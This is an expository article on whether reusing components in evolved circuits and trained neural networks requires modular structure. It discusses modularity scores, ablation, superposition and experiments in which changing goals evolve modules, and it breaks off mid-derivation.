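# Modularity and reuse in evolved and learned systems: does reusing components require modules?

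## What are modules and reuse, and how are they measured?

A system is modular if it is made of parts that work largely on their own. Reuse means that one part serves several purposes, so the system solves a shared problem only once. Engineers usually achieve reuse through modules. For example, a programmer writes a function once and calls it from many places. Organisms and trained neural networks may reuse parts without being modular, so handling many tasks efficiently is not enough to show that a system consists of modules.

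In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved simulated networks on a small recognition task. Each network receives an image of eight black or white pixels, four in each half. Certain patterns count as an object in the left half, and slightly different patterns count as one in the right half. The network must report whether both halves contain an object. Later the goal changes, and it must report whether either half does.

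One obvious design has a left detector, a right detector and a final stage that combines their answers. The left detector is a module, which is a part whose elements interact much more with one another than with the rest of the system, or which does one job largely independently. Its interface is the limited set of signals it exchanges with the rest of the system. Here, those signals are four pixel inputs and one yes-or-no output indicating whether the pixels form an object. The four pixels can form 16 patterns, but the final stage needs only the yes-or-no answer.

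Modularity comes in degrees, because some tasks need wider interfaces than others. Clune and colleagues also tried the task of detecting whether any four of the eight pixels are black, which they class as non-modular because it requires information from every pixel. A designer could still count the black pixels on each side and pass on the two counts, but each count has five possible values, while a detector's answer has two.

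When the goal changes from "both" to "either" and the same left detector keeps working, the circuit reuses it. Reuse in this sense requires the same physical part (the same weights, neurons or genes) to serve more than one task. Now suppose the circuit must answer both questions at once, on two separate outputs. A single left detector could feed both outputs, which is reuse, or each output could have its own left detector built to the same design, which is copying. Copying solves a recurring subproblem with a separate duplicate in each place. It saves no material, and repairing one duplicate does not change the others.

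In ordinary usage, "reuse" can include copying. The article *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes eyes, hearts and livers as modules that recur across species, "re-used" with little change. These organs are copies, since each animal grows its own.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of modules in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run.

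Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within a room will roughly agree while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In a table of the heat flow rates between all pairs of cubicles, with the cubicles of each room listed together, the large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one reading per room is enough to describe how the building will change.

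That one reading works much like the detector's yes-or-no signal, since both summarise everything the rest of the system needs. But the heat flow between rooms is weak, while the detector's signal can determine the whole answer. An interface can therefore be narrow without being weak. This matters for reuse because a part with hardly any effect on the rest would not be worth reusing.

Simon also used a parable to argue that such systems should be common. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever the telephone interrupts the work. Tempus adds the parts one by one. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger subassembly, and combines ten of the larger ones into a watch. With a one per cent chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus would need about four thousand times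 as long per watch, though he warned against taking the figure seriously. The parable is about stability during construction and would work equally well if no two subassemblies were alike, so on its own it gives no reason to expect reuse.

Simon also remarked that hierarchic systems usually consist of a few kinds of subsystem in many arrangements, as proteins consist of twenty kinds of amino acid. But each protein molecule contains its own amino acids, so this too is copying. Winther (2001) argues in *Varieties of Modules* that new modules are more likely to arise from duplicates of existing ones that take on other roles than from nothing, which is a reason to expect copying to be widespread in organisms.

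Biologists still start from Simon's idea of near-decomposability. *Life's building blocks* (Huitzil and Huepe, 2024) uses it to explain modularity, and lists the reuse and recombination of components first among modularity's four evolutionary advantages. Usage varies more in other fields. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) reports that there is no universally agreed definition, and that a module may have to be autonomous, specialised, combinable, replaceable or reusable, depending on the field. If the definition includes reusability, then reusable parts are trivially modules, so the claim that reuse requires modules is informative only if the two terms are defined separately.

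### Structure and function

The definition of a module given above covers two kinds of modularity, and a system can have one without the other. Structural modularity is modularity in the pattern of connections, regardless of what the parts do. Functional modularity is modularity in what the parts do, which is evident when disabling or isolating a part affects one function but not others.

Winther makes a similar distinction in biology, where a module may have no functional role, one, or several. An insect's compound eye and a vertebrate's camera eye both serve vision, but they differ in structure and in how they focus and adjust to light, so knowing the function would not reveal the structure.

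In the image task, the connections might form two dense clusters that each receive pixels from both halves of the image. The circuit would be structurally modular, but the clusters would not divide the task into left and right. Left detection might instead depend on neurons scattered across a tangled network. If disabling only those neurons removed left detection and nothing else, they would form a functional module that would not be visible in a wiring diagram.

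Clune and colleagues therefore measured function separately from structure. They split each network into the two groups that gave the highest structural score, then checked whether the left and right pixels fell into different groups. Because that check still depends on the wiring, they also looked for pairs of neurons whose outputs perfectly answered the left and right subproblems. This is a more direct test of function, but finding the right answer at a neuron does not show that the rest of the network depends on it.

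### Scoring structure with Q

The standard structural score comes from the physicists Newman and Girvan (2003), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. They wanted to know how good a given division of a network into groups is. The share of links that fall inside groups will not do as a measure, because putting the whole network into one group gives a perfect score and no information. Their score, Q, subtracts the share one would expect by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

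$$Q = \sum_{s=1}^{m}\left[\frac{L_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the $m$ modules of the division. $L$ is the number of links in the whole network, and $L_s$ is the number with both ends inside module $s$. The degree of a node is the number of links that touch it, and $d_s$ is the total degree of the nodes in module $s$. The squared term is the fraction of links expected inside module $s$ by chance. A network with $L$ links has $2L$ link ends, and $d_s$ of them are in module $s$. If the ends paired up at random, both ends of a link would be in module $s$ with probability about $(d_s/2L)^2$.

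Two triangles joined by one link have seven links in all, so $L = 7$. Each triangle has three internal links. Two of its corners have degree 2 and the corner joined to the other triangle has degree 3, so $d_s = 7$. Treating each triangle as a module, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, for a total of Q ≈ 0.36. The documentation for *modularity* in the software library NetworkX gives the same value for this graph. Treating the whole graph as a single module gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. A poor division that groups the two joined corners into one module, and the remaining two corners of each triangle into a module of their own, gives about 0.08.

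A network's Q is normally the highest value over all its possible divisions. The number of divisions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so algorithms search for a good division without trying them all. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

Random networks can reach high values of Q by chance, so Fortunato and Barthélemy hold that a network's Q is meaningful only when compared with that of a random graph of the same size. The highest Q that a large connected network can reach also rises with the number of links, L. It is about 1 − 2/√L, or 0.8 for 100 links and 0.98 for 10,000. Some studies of evolved networks therefore subtract the average Q of comparable random networks and divide by the difference between that average and the highest attainable Q.

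Fortunato and Barthélemy's main result, which is more damaging, is that maximising Q can merge two modules with fewer than about √(L/2) internal links each, even if every node in each module links to every other node in it and only one link joins the pair. When L, the number of links in the network, is 20,000, the threshold is 100. Maximising Q could therefore merge a small, self-contained detector in a large network with its neighbour, even though a search for reusable parts is meant to find such detectors. NetworkX offers an adjustable resolution parameter that favours larger or smaller groups, but the modules found then depend partly on the chosen setting.

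### Why Q fits neural networks badly

An artificial neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming signals by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Positive weights excite the receiving neuron and negative weights inhibit it.

Training usually means gradient descent. The procedure starts from random weights, measures the network's error on a batch of examples, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. A genetic algorithm scores a population of networks, gives the better ones more offspring, and alters the offspring at random, without calculating how each weight affects the error. Clune and colleagues measured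 performance as the percentage of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly.

Q was designed for networks in which a link is either present or absent. To apply it to weights, an analyst must first turn them into links, perhaps by ignoring their signs, dropping the small ones, or linking neurons whose activity correlates. These choices can give different scores, and none is clearly right. A Q based on the size of the weights may also change when the network's computation doesn't. This can happen with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative, if an analyst multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten.

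Connections can also cancel each other out. Suppose a neuron in the left detector sends its output to two neurons in the right detector, which receive no other input and have equal incoming weights. Those two neurons always produce equal outputs. If one feeds the right detector's answer with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, the left side has no influence on that answer, but Q still counts two links between the modules. Q can also understate influence, since a single link may carry the signal on which the whole answer depends.

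### Testing function by ablation and isolation

Functional tests avoid this problem by intervening on the network. One such test, ablation, disables a part or replaces its activity to see which abilities are impaired. In the image circuit, one could fix the left detector's output at "no object" and run all 256 images. Under the "both" goal, the circuit would then fail on exactly the images with an object on each side, and under the "either" goal, on those with an object only on the left. Failures under each goal are evidence that the circuit reuses the left detector, and an intact right detector is evidence of functional modularity.

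Ablation results are harder to interpret in real systems. Setting a neuron to zero may feed the rest of the network a value that never occurs in normal operation, and that unusual value may cause the resulting errors. Researchers often substitute the neuron's average activity, or its activity on a different input, instead. If a second copy of a part can take over, ablating the first has no visible effect, even if the system normally uses it. And if losing a part harms task A but not task B, both tasks may still use it, with A more sensitive to its loss. The case for separate modules is much stronger if losing some other part harms B but not A.

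The complementary test is to isolate a part and check whether it still works. Biologists do this routinely; the essay *Evolution of Modularity* mentions protein subunits that retain their function when fused to other proteins. For neural networks, the usual tool is a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or set to zero. Researchers freeze the trained weights and search for a mask that leaves a subnetwork able to perform one chosen subtask, usually penalizing each weight kept. Sun and Guyon cite Csordás and colleagues, who used masks to find the weights solely responsible for individual classes in an image classifier.

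The overlap between the masks for two tasks is a measure of reuse, since weights in both masks serve both tasks. It needs a baseline, because two random masks that each keep half the weights will share about a quarter of all the weights, and two masks that each keep 90 per cent must share at least 80 per cent. The search for a mask is also a kind of training and might assemble a solution that the original network never used, so running the same search on an untrained network is a sensible control.

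### Transformers and superposition

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each of the model's layers, several attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block passes each token's numbers through a wide row of neurons. The heads and MLP blocks add their results to the stream, where later layers can use them.

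Researchers study these models at two scales. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. The component level counts each head and each MLP block as one part, for a total of 156. The neuron level counts the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, for a total of 36,864. A circuit is the subset of parts that experiments find causally responsible for a behaviour. Recurrence across examples means that the same parts appear in the circuits for different examples of one task. Reuse is a stronger finding because the same parts must appear in the circuits for at least two tasks.

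The shared stream makes structural scores even less informative. Every component can use what any component in an earlier layer has added, so a wiring diagram links nearly every component to all those in later layers. If narrow interfaces exist, they must depend on which combinations of the stream's numbers each component uses.

A single neuron may not be the right unit either. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across multiple neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows 120° apart. To read a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds the products. The result is 1 if only that concept is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is, so setting negative results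 to zero gives the right answer. If two concepts are present, the result for each drops to 0.5, and if all three are present, all three results are zero. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that seldom occur together.

Ablating the first of these two neurons removes the first concept and lowers the readings of the other two from 1 to 0.75. The three concepts therefore look entangled when judged one neuron at a time, although the intact network can read each of them separately.

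## Why would reusing a component require it to be a module?

The argument that reuse needs modules has four steps.

1. Different tasks share subproblems.
2. Solving a shared subproblem once, and using the solution in every task that needs it, is cheaper than solving it afresh for each task.
3. A solution that several tasks use must mean the same thing to all of them.
4. It therefore needs a stable interface, and inner workings that do not depend on which task is using it. A part like that is a module.

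Step 1 is usually true. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) gives the example of someone learning to ride a scooter who already knows the traffic rules from riding a bike. Step 2 is mostly arithmetic. Step 4 is the weak point because it draws a stronger conclusion than step 3 supports.

### What sharing saves

Suppose there are 10 subproblems and one task for every pair of them, which makes 45 tasks. Solving a subproblem takes 100 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), and combining two solutions into an answer takes 10. If every task has its own network, each network needs 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 parameters, for a total of 9,450. If the tasks share the subproblem solutions, the 10 solutions take 1,000 parameters and the 45 combinations take 450, for a total of 1,450.

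The saving grows with the number of subproblems. With 100 of them there would be 4,950 tasks, and separate networks would need about 17 times as many parameters as shared ones, up from 6.5 times. The shared solutions don't have to suit every task perfectly. In the smaller example sharing saves 8,000 parameters, so each of the 45 tasks could use up to 177 more parameters to adapt the shared solutions, and sharing would still need fewer parameters than separate networks.

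Sharing can also save training examples. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) attributes this to training the shared part on examples from every task, whereas separate learners must each learn it from only their own examples. According to *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (2015), the number of examples per task needed to learn the shared part approaches zero as the number of tasks goes to infinity.

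*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives a formula for a simple case in which each input consists of d numbers, a shared linear map reduces them to k, and each of T tasks makes its prediction from those k. The number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as (kT + dk³)/ε², compared with roughly dT/ε² for learning each task separately by linear regression. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, and ignoring ε and constants, 1,000 tasks need about 130,000 examples with sharing and a million without. For 100 tasks the figures are 125,500 and 100,000, so sharing may reduce the number of examples needed only when there are enough tasks.

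None of these calculations mentions modules. The savings come from having one shared part, whatever that part looks like inside.

### Reuse without internal modules

A system that reuses a part across tasks can be written as

$$f_t(x) = g_t(h(x))$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ is the shared part, $g_t$ is the readout for task $t$, and $f_t(x)$ is the answer. The function $h$ is the same for every task, as step 3 demands. If $h$ also received the task as an input, the same weights could do one job in one task and a different job in the next. The tasks would then share weights without sharing a solution, and the saving on subproblems would not follow.

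In the example, $h$ takes an input and produces ten numbers, one for each subproblem. A boundary separates $h$ from the readouts, so $h$ as a whole is a module in a weak sense. But $h$ contains 1,000 of the 1,450 parameters, and the argument was meant to be about the ten solutions inside it. Those solutions need not be separate, because $h$ could be a dense network in which every neuron helps compute all ten answers, and all 45 tasks could still reuse it.

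Even the ten outputs need not be separate. Take any invertible 10-by-10 matrix $R$, which mixes ten numbers in a way that another matrix, $R^{-1}$, can undo. Replace $h$ by $Rh$ and, if the readouts are linear, replace each $g_t$ by $g_t R^{-1}$. The answers stay the same, because

$$g_t R^{-1}\,R\,h(x) = g_t\,h(x).$$

For two solutions, $a$ and $b$, one such mixture sets the two output neurons to $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$. A task that needs $3a + b$ can compute it as $2u + v$. Other tasks can recover $a$ as $(u + v)/2$ and $b$ as $(u - v)/2$. Every task still uses the same two solutions, but neither neuron encodes just one of them, and setting $u$ to zero corrupts both.

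Storing $R$ as an extra layer adds only 100 weights, which raises the total parameter count from 1,450 to 1,550. A linear readout of ten outputs fits within the limit of 10 parameters per combination.

The replacement is exact only where the signals pass linearly from the shared part to the readouts. If each output neuron applied a non-linear function to its sum, mixing the sums beforehand would generally change the answers. A preference for few connections also restricts mixing, because a readout that needs two of the ten solutions has two non-zero weights before mixing and usually ten afterwards. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the tasks, pushing the readouts towards few non-zero weights can yield a disentangled representation, one that keeps different components in different coordinates. In that case, the pressure to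 separate components comes from the sparse readouts rather than from reuse alone.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes a search for separation between tasks that is hidden when individual neurons mix them. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each network, they searched for a transformation of the neurons' activity that would put the two tasks into separate blocks of coordinates. They set one block to zero at every time step, undid the transformation, and measured performance on both tasks.

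When Saha and colleagues ablated groups of individual neurons in tanh networks, whose neurons' output levels off at −1 and 1, the score for selective damage was 0.00. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation and to 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear map. Networks using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, scored 0.59 without either. The tanh networks therefore had a separation that ablating individual neurons did not reveal, but the two tasks had nothing to share, so the result is not evidence of reuse.

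Whether the mixed network counts as modular depends on the definition. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model modular if its output can be rewritten as a combination of the outputs of separate modules. If the ten solutions were separate before mixing, the mixed network is still modular by this definition, because the combining function can include $R^{-1}$. A structural score computed from the connections could be much lower after mixing.

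### What competence does require

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to proving that good performance requires modularity. The agent in the paper keeps some memory of its past observations and actions, and bets on whether an outcome will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, and the right bet wins with probability at least ½ + γ in each case. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way and will do badly in at least one case.

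Nayebi then divides the tests into blocks. For each block $i$, the probability of such a confusion is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's average regret (the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible) and $p_i$ is the block's share of the tests. With ten equal blocks, γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.001, the bound is 3 per cent for every block. For a block with a very small share the bound is too loose to say much.

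Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". It concerns which distinctions the memory $h$ preserves, not where it stores them, so a memory that spreads every block over every neuron satisfies the theorem as long as it keeps all the relevant distinctions. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret and their memories make no superfluous distinctions, those memories agree up to an invertible recoding, such as multiplication by $R$.

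Step 4 also moves too quickly from a stable interface to a narrow one. In the image task, the left detector's yes-or-no signal is enough for the "both" and "either" goals. A new task of identifying which pattern was on the left would need a signal with up to 16 values. Reusing the detector for that task too would require a wider interface, so reuse can work against modularity. How much information a shared part must pass on depends on the whole collection of tasks. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) shows that two collections can require different amounts of shared information even when they distinguish exactly the same pairs of situations and their individual questions are equally difficult.

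### Copying, and moving parts between systems

A system can also avoid the demands of step 3 by not sharing components. The 45 separate networks contain 90 solutions to ten subproblems. They use more resources, but no signal has to mean the same thing in two tasks, and each solution can adapt to its own task. If some process copies a finished solution, as gene duplication can, the system has to solve each subproblem only once, though it must still store all 90 solutions.

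Those 45 networks are also perfectly modular, with one module per task and no connections between them. So modules don't guarantee reuse, and boundaries in the wrong places prevent it. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) describes how giving each task its own subset of the parameters reduces interference between tasks but limits what one task can gain from computation done for another.

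The argument is much stronger for parts that have to work in another system. Salatiello reviews Baldwin and Clark's six operations in modular engineering, including "porting", or using an existing module in a new system. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) says a reusable module should be portable, isolated, composable and stable. A dense $h$ is stable, and new readouts can use it where it is. But an engineer who wants only one of its ten solutions must either take the whole of $h$ or first work out how to separate that solution from the others. Every signal that passed between the part and the rest of the old system also needs a substitute in the new one, which is a good reason to want a narrow interface.

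In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), researchers trained one network on several arithmetic rules, then extracted a part for each rule using a penalty that favours few weights. They connected the parts to compute a(a + b), either by adding first and then multiplying, or as a² + ab. The parts still performed useful computations in these arrangements without retraining, but the researchers had to specify the interfaces between them. Separately, they found that training five single-task networks took 4.78 times the resources needed to train the joint network and extract its parts.

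### Three different claims

The claim that reuse needs modules may mean that reuse logically requires them, that reuse makes them advantageous, or that evolution and training actually produce them.

The dense $h$ shows that reuse within one system does not logically require a module, unless "module" is defined broadly enough to cover the whole shared part. Moving a single solution to another system comes closer to requiring one, because someone has to be able to separate that solution from the rest.

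The equation $f_t(x) = g_t(h(x))$ leaves out factors that affect whether modules are advantageous. Connections may use a lot of resources, tasks may change, or training examples may be scarce. Any of these could favour a modular $h$ over a dense one that produces the same outputs.

Even if a modular design has an advantage, an optimiser may not find it. An optimiser can reach a design only through intermediate designs that score well enough, and the benefits of modularity may come later. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* quotes a textbook, *Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, on why evolving networks drift away from modules: "there are many possible connections that break modularity and increase fitness". If most available improvements are shortcut connections between modules, a search that scores only current performance will add them.

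Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* that an architecture can guarantee that a network combines the outputs of its modules, but not that each module learns a useful job of its own. A network built with ten modules may still spread each of ten subproblems across all of them.

### Adapting to a changed task

A modular design may have an advantage because it can adapt by changing fewer parameters. In the shared modular design, a new way of combining two solutions needs 10 new parameters. If a subproblem changes, adjusting the 100 parameters that solve it benefits all nine tasks that use the solution. Separate networks would have to adjust 900 parameters in nine places. In a dense $h$, changing any of the 1,000 parameters can affect all ten answers, so correcting one answer may require readjusting everything else.

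Having more parameters makes the search harder. Suppose an improvement requires ten parameters to move in the right directions at the same time. Randomly chosen directions would all be right about once in 1,024 attempts, or about once in a million with 20 parameters. Real searches do better because they can usually improve in small steps, but a genetic algorithm still has to find useful changes by trial and error.

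The argument is weaker for gradient descent, which calculates a direction for every parameter at once, and it has no force for some non-modular designs trained this way. If $R$ is a rotation, and the modular and mixed networks start from corresponding weights, each step of plain gradient descent in one network corresponds exactly to a step in the other. The two networks therefore learn equally fast, even though the mixed network spreads every solution over all its output neurons. Mutation is different, because a random change to a single weight can affect one solution in the modular network but several in the mixed one.

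Even for mutation, the argument has a gap. A modular design needs few changes for many possible new tasks, but a non-modular design may need even fewer for one particular change of task. Suppose a system must switch between two tasks. A non-modular network could compute the answers to both all the time and use a single weight to select one. It would adapt by changing one parameter, whereas the modular design changes up to ten, but it would be no better prepared for a third task. If the same switch happens repeatedly, selection may favour the non-modular network. A failed replication of an experiment with changing goals revealed this possibility. The search argument is therefore most convincing when future changes are varied and the system cannot be tuned to any one of them in advance.

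Sharing also makes some changes harder. If only one of the nine tasks that use a solution needs a different version, changing the shared part may disrupt the other eight. Giving that task a separate version adds 100 parameters but leaves the other tasks unaffected. So a changing environment can favour modules that are copied rather than reused.

### How many examples does a modular network need?

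In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive a different advantage, which is that modular networks can need less training data. They compare a modular network with an ordinary, "monolithic" one on inputs that vary in $m$ dimensions. In their model, the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with $m$ for the monolithic network, but does not depend on $m$ for a modular network on a suitably modular task.

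This result rests on strong assumptions. The correct answer must be a sum of the outputs of several modules. Each module receives only $b$ numbers, computed from the full input by a linear projection, and $b$ stays small as $m$ grows. The network must have the same form. To make the mathematics tractable, Boopathy and colleagues also assume that the network's output is a linear function of its parameters, that the features those parameters multiply are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and that training picks the smallest parameter values that fit the examples.

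A network with $p$ parameters cannot capture the whole of the target function. In their model, the variance that it cannot capture is

$$c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}} \;\text{ (monolithic)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-b}} \;\text{ (modular)}$$

where $c$ sets the overall scale and $\Omega$ controls how quickly the difficulty grows with dimension. To take an illustrative case, let $\Omega = 2$, $p = 1{,}000$, $m = 10$ and $b = 1$. The monolithic network then misses about 99 per cent of $c$, and the modular network about 3 per cent.

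When the training data contain more output values than the network has parameters, the expected test error is this missed variance multiplied by a factor that does not involve $m$. The modular network's missed variance does not involve $m$ either, so the number of examples the network needs does not depend on $m$. With less data, its test error does depend on $m$, but only linearly.

The exponential difficulty of the monolithic case is built into the model, in line with earlier work on learning functions of many variables. The theorem shows that giving the modules narrow inputs removes this difficulty. It does not show that a monolithic network could never find the same projections, because a model that is linear in its parameters has fixed features, while real networks can learn new ones from the data. The setting also involves no reuse, since each module contributes to the sum once and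 serves a single task. The theorem therefore supports an advantage for modules when the task is modular, whether or not anything is reused.

The experiments by Boopathy and colleagues also show that training may not find the right solution even when a network has the right architecture. On a task built from sine waves, a modular network trained in the usual way from random weights did worse than the monolithic one, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising modular networks. They then added a preliminary step that searches for projections with which the network can fit the data using small parameter values. With this step, the modular network did better than both alternatives. It also did better than both at classifying several small photographs at once, and it could handle combinations of classes missing from its training data. Even then, the number of examples it needed on the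 sine task kept rising with $m$, contrary to the theory.

The ordinary modular network sometimes did better than the monolithic network. On a non-linear version of the sine task with five modules and five input dimensions, the average test error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network, and 0.39 for the modular network with the preliminary step.

Researchers disagree about whether networks need built-in modules for compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar subproblems. Jarvis and colleagues argue that they do, based on an analysis of linear modules on a deliberately minimal family of datasets. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks can acquire the ability just from more data and larger models, as long as the training tasks cover the space of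 possible tasks well enough. This counts against the general claim that networks need built-in modules, though such modules may still help when the training data cover few of the combinations.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports experiments on vision models which suggest that the diversity of the data matters more than the amount, and that training on more of the possible combinations forces models to represent concepts as components that add together. The mixed neurons $u$ and $v$ also have this additive structure, so this structure does not require a separate neuron for each concept.

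## Do changing goals make evolution build modules?

Organisms have organs, but simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs whose parts cannot work on their own. One proposed explanation is that simulations tend to keep the goal fixed, while organisms face a series of goals that share subproblems. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) tested this idea in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They used modularly varying goals, a sequence of goals that combine the same subproblems in different ways, and their simulated circuits and neural networks became modular. Later work explains how this can happen in a simple mathematical model, but attempts to reproduce the effect in other settings have had mixed results.

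### Why a fixed goal gives tangled designs

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, give two reasons why non-modular solutions evolve. These solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually score slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular solution soon loses it.

Most random new connections will break modularity because they join neurons in different modules. Ten neurons, for example, form 45 pairs, of which 25 cross between modules if the neurons are split into two modules of five, and 40 do if they are split into five modules of two. Selection keeps any of these connections that raise the score.

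### Circuits that switch between AND and OR

Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1, and a large enough circuit of them can compute any logical function. Each circuit had a genome, a string of bits that specified its wiring. A circuit's fitness was the fraction of possible inputs for which it gave the right answer.

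One goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution typically produced a compact, tangled circuit of ten gates. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this function and (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). The two functions disagree on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that was perfect before a switch was wrong on half of them just after it.

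The runs with switching typically produced modular circuits. Kashtan and colleagues describe one with 11 gates, arranged in two XOR modules and a third module that combines their outputs. At each switch, mutations rewired only the third module. A lineage with this design can recover quickly because it has little to change.

The modular circuit needs its eleventh gate only for the OR goal. An XOR takes four NAND gates, an AND takes two and an OR takes three, so a designer could build a modular circuit for the AND goal, with two XORs and an AND, from ten gates, as many as the tangled circuit had. In this example, the large number of tangled circuits seems to explain the fixed-goal result better than any saving in gates.

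The two XOR modules are copies, each with its own gates. The same XOR gates are reused over time, for the AND goal in one period and the OR goal in the next, so no circuit has to meet both goals at once.

Kashtan and Alon found the same pattern in small neural networks evolved on the eight-pixel image task that Clune and colleagues later used. Networks that evolved on the fixed "both" goal were not modular. When the goal alternated between "both" and "either", the networks developed a left detector, a right detector and a small final part, and only the final part changed each time the goal switched.

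Changing goals did not produce modules when the goals were unrelated to one another. In those cases, populations usually found no good solution to any of the goals.

### Faster evolution

Changing the goal also made evolution faster, although a population that keeps switching spends much of its time on other goals. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, compared the median number of generations that populations needed to go from random genomes to a perfect solution. If $T_F$ is that number under a fixed goal and $T_M$ is the number under modularly varying goals, then for logic circuits

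$$\frac{T_F}{T_M} \propto T_F^{\,0.7 \pm 0.1}.$$

Changing goals speed up evolution more when the goal is harder. If one fixed goal takes 100 times as long to reach as another, an exponent of 0.7 implies that the speed-up for the harder goal is about 25 times as large. Under changing goals, the harder goal then takes only about four times as long as the easier one.

A population might find solutions faster for reasons unrelated to modules, so a speed-up doesn't by itself show that modules evolved. Some randomly chosen sequences of goals also gave a mild speed-up.

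### A model with an exact solution

To see why alternating goals could have these effects, Kashtan and colleagues built a model that they could solve with algebra. The inputs and outputs are lists of $N$ numbers. The evolving system is an $N \times N$ matrix $A$, in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from input $j$ to output $i$. A goal asks the system to turn a given input $v$ into a given output $u$. Fitness is the benefit of getting the output right minus a cost for the connections:

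$$F(A) = F_0 - \lVert Av - u \rVert^2 - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2$$

Here $F_0$ is the greatest possible benefit and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, so accuracy matters much more than cost. A modular matrix has non-zero entries only in blocks along the diagonal, like Simon's table of heat flows, so each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The entries in each row of the matrix must add up to 1. The identity matrix $I$ satisfies this condition, and so does a matrix of halves, $H$:

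$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries add up to 2 for the identity matrix $I$ and to 1 for $H$, whose entries are all one half, so the penalty is $2\varepsilon$ for $I$ and $\varepsilon$ for $H$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the fittest matrix is almost exactly $H$, which is not modular at all because each output depends equally on both inputs.

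Now suppose the goal alternates with a second one, which is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The matrix of halves fails because it turns this input into (0, 0). The first output is right under both goals only if $a_{11} + a_{12}$ and $a_{11} - a_{12}$ both equal 1, which requires $a_{11} = 1$ and $a_{12} = 0$. The same reasoning gives (0, 1) for the second row, so the identity is the only matrix that satisfies both goals.

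At any given moment, though, the system faces only one of the goals. To see how it can still reach a solution to both, let $s = a_{11} + a_{12}$ and $d = a_{11} - a_{12}$. Kashtan and colleagues assume that each entry changes in proportion to the slope of the fitness function. In suitable units of time, the first row then changes under the first goal according to

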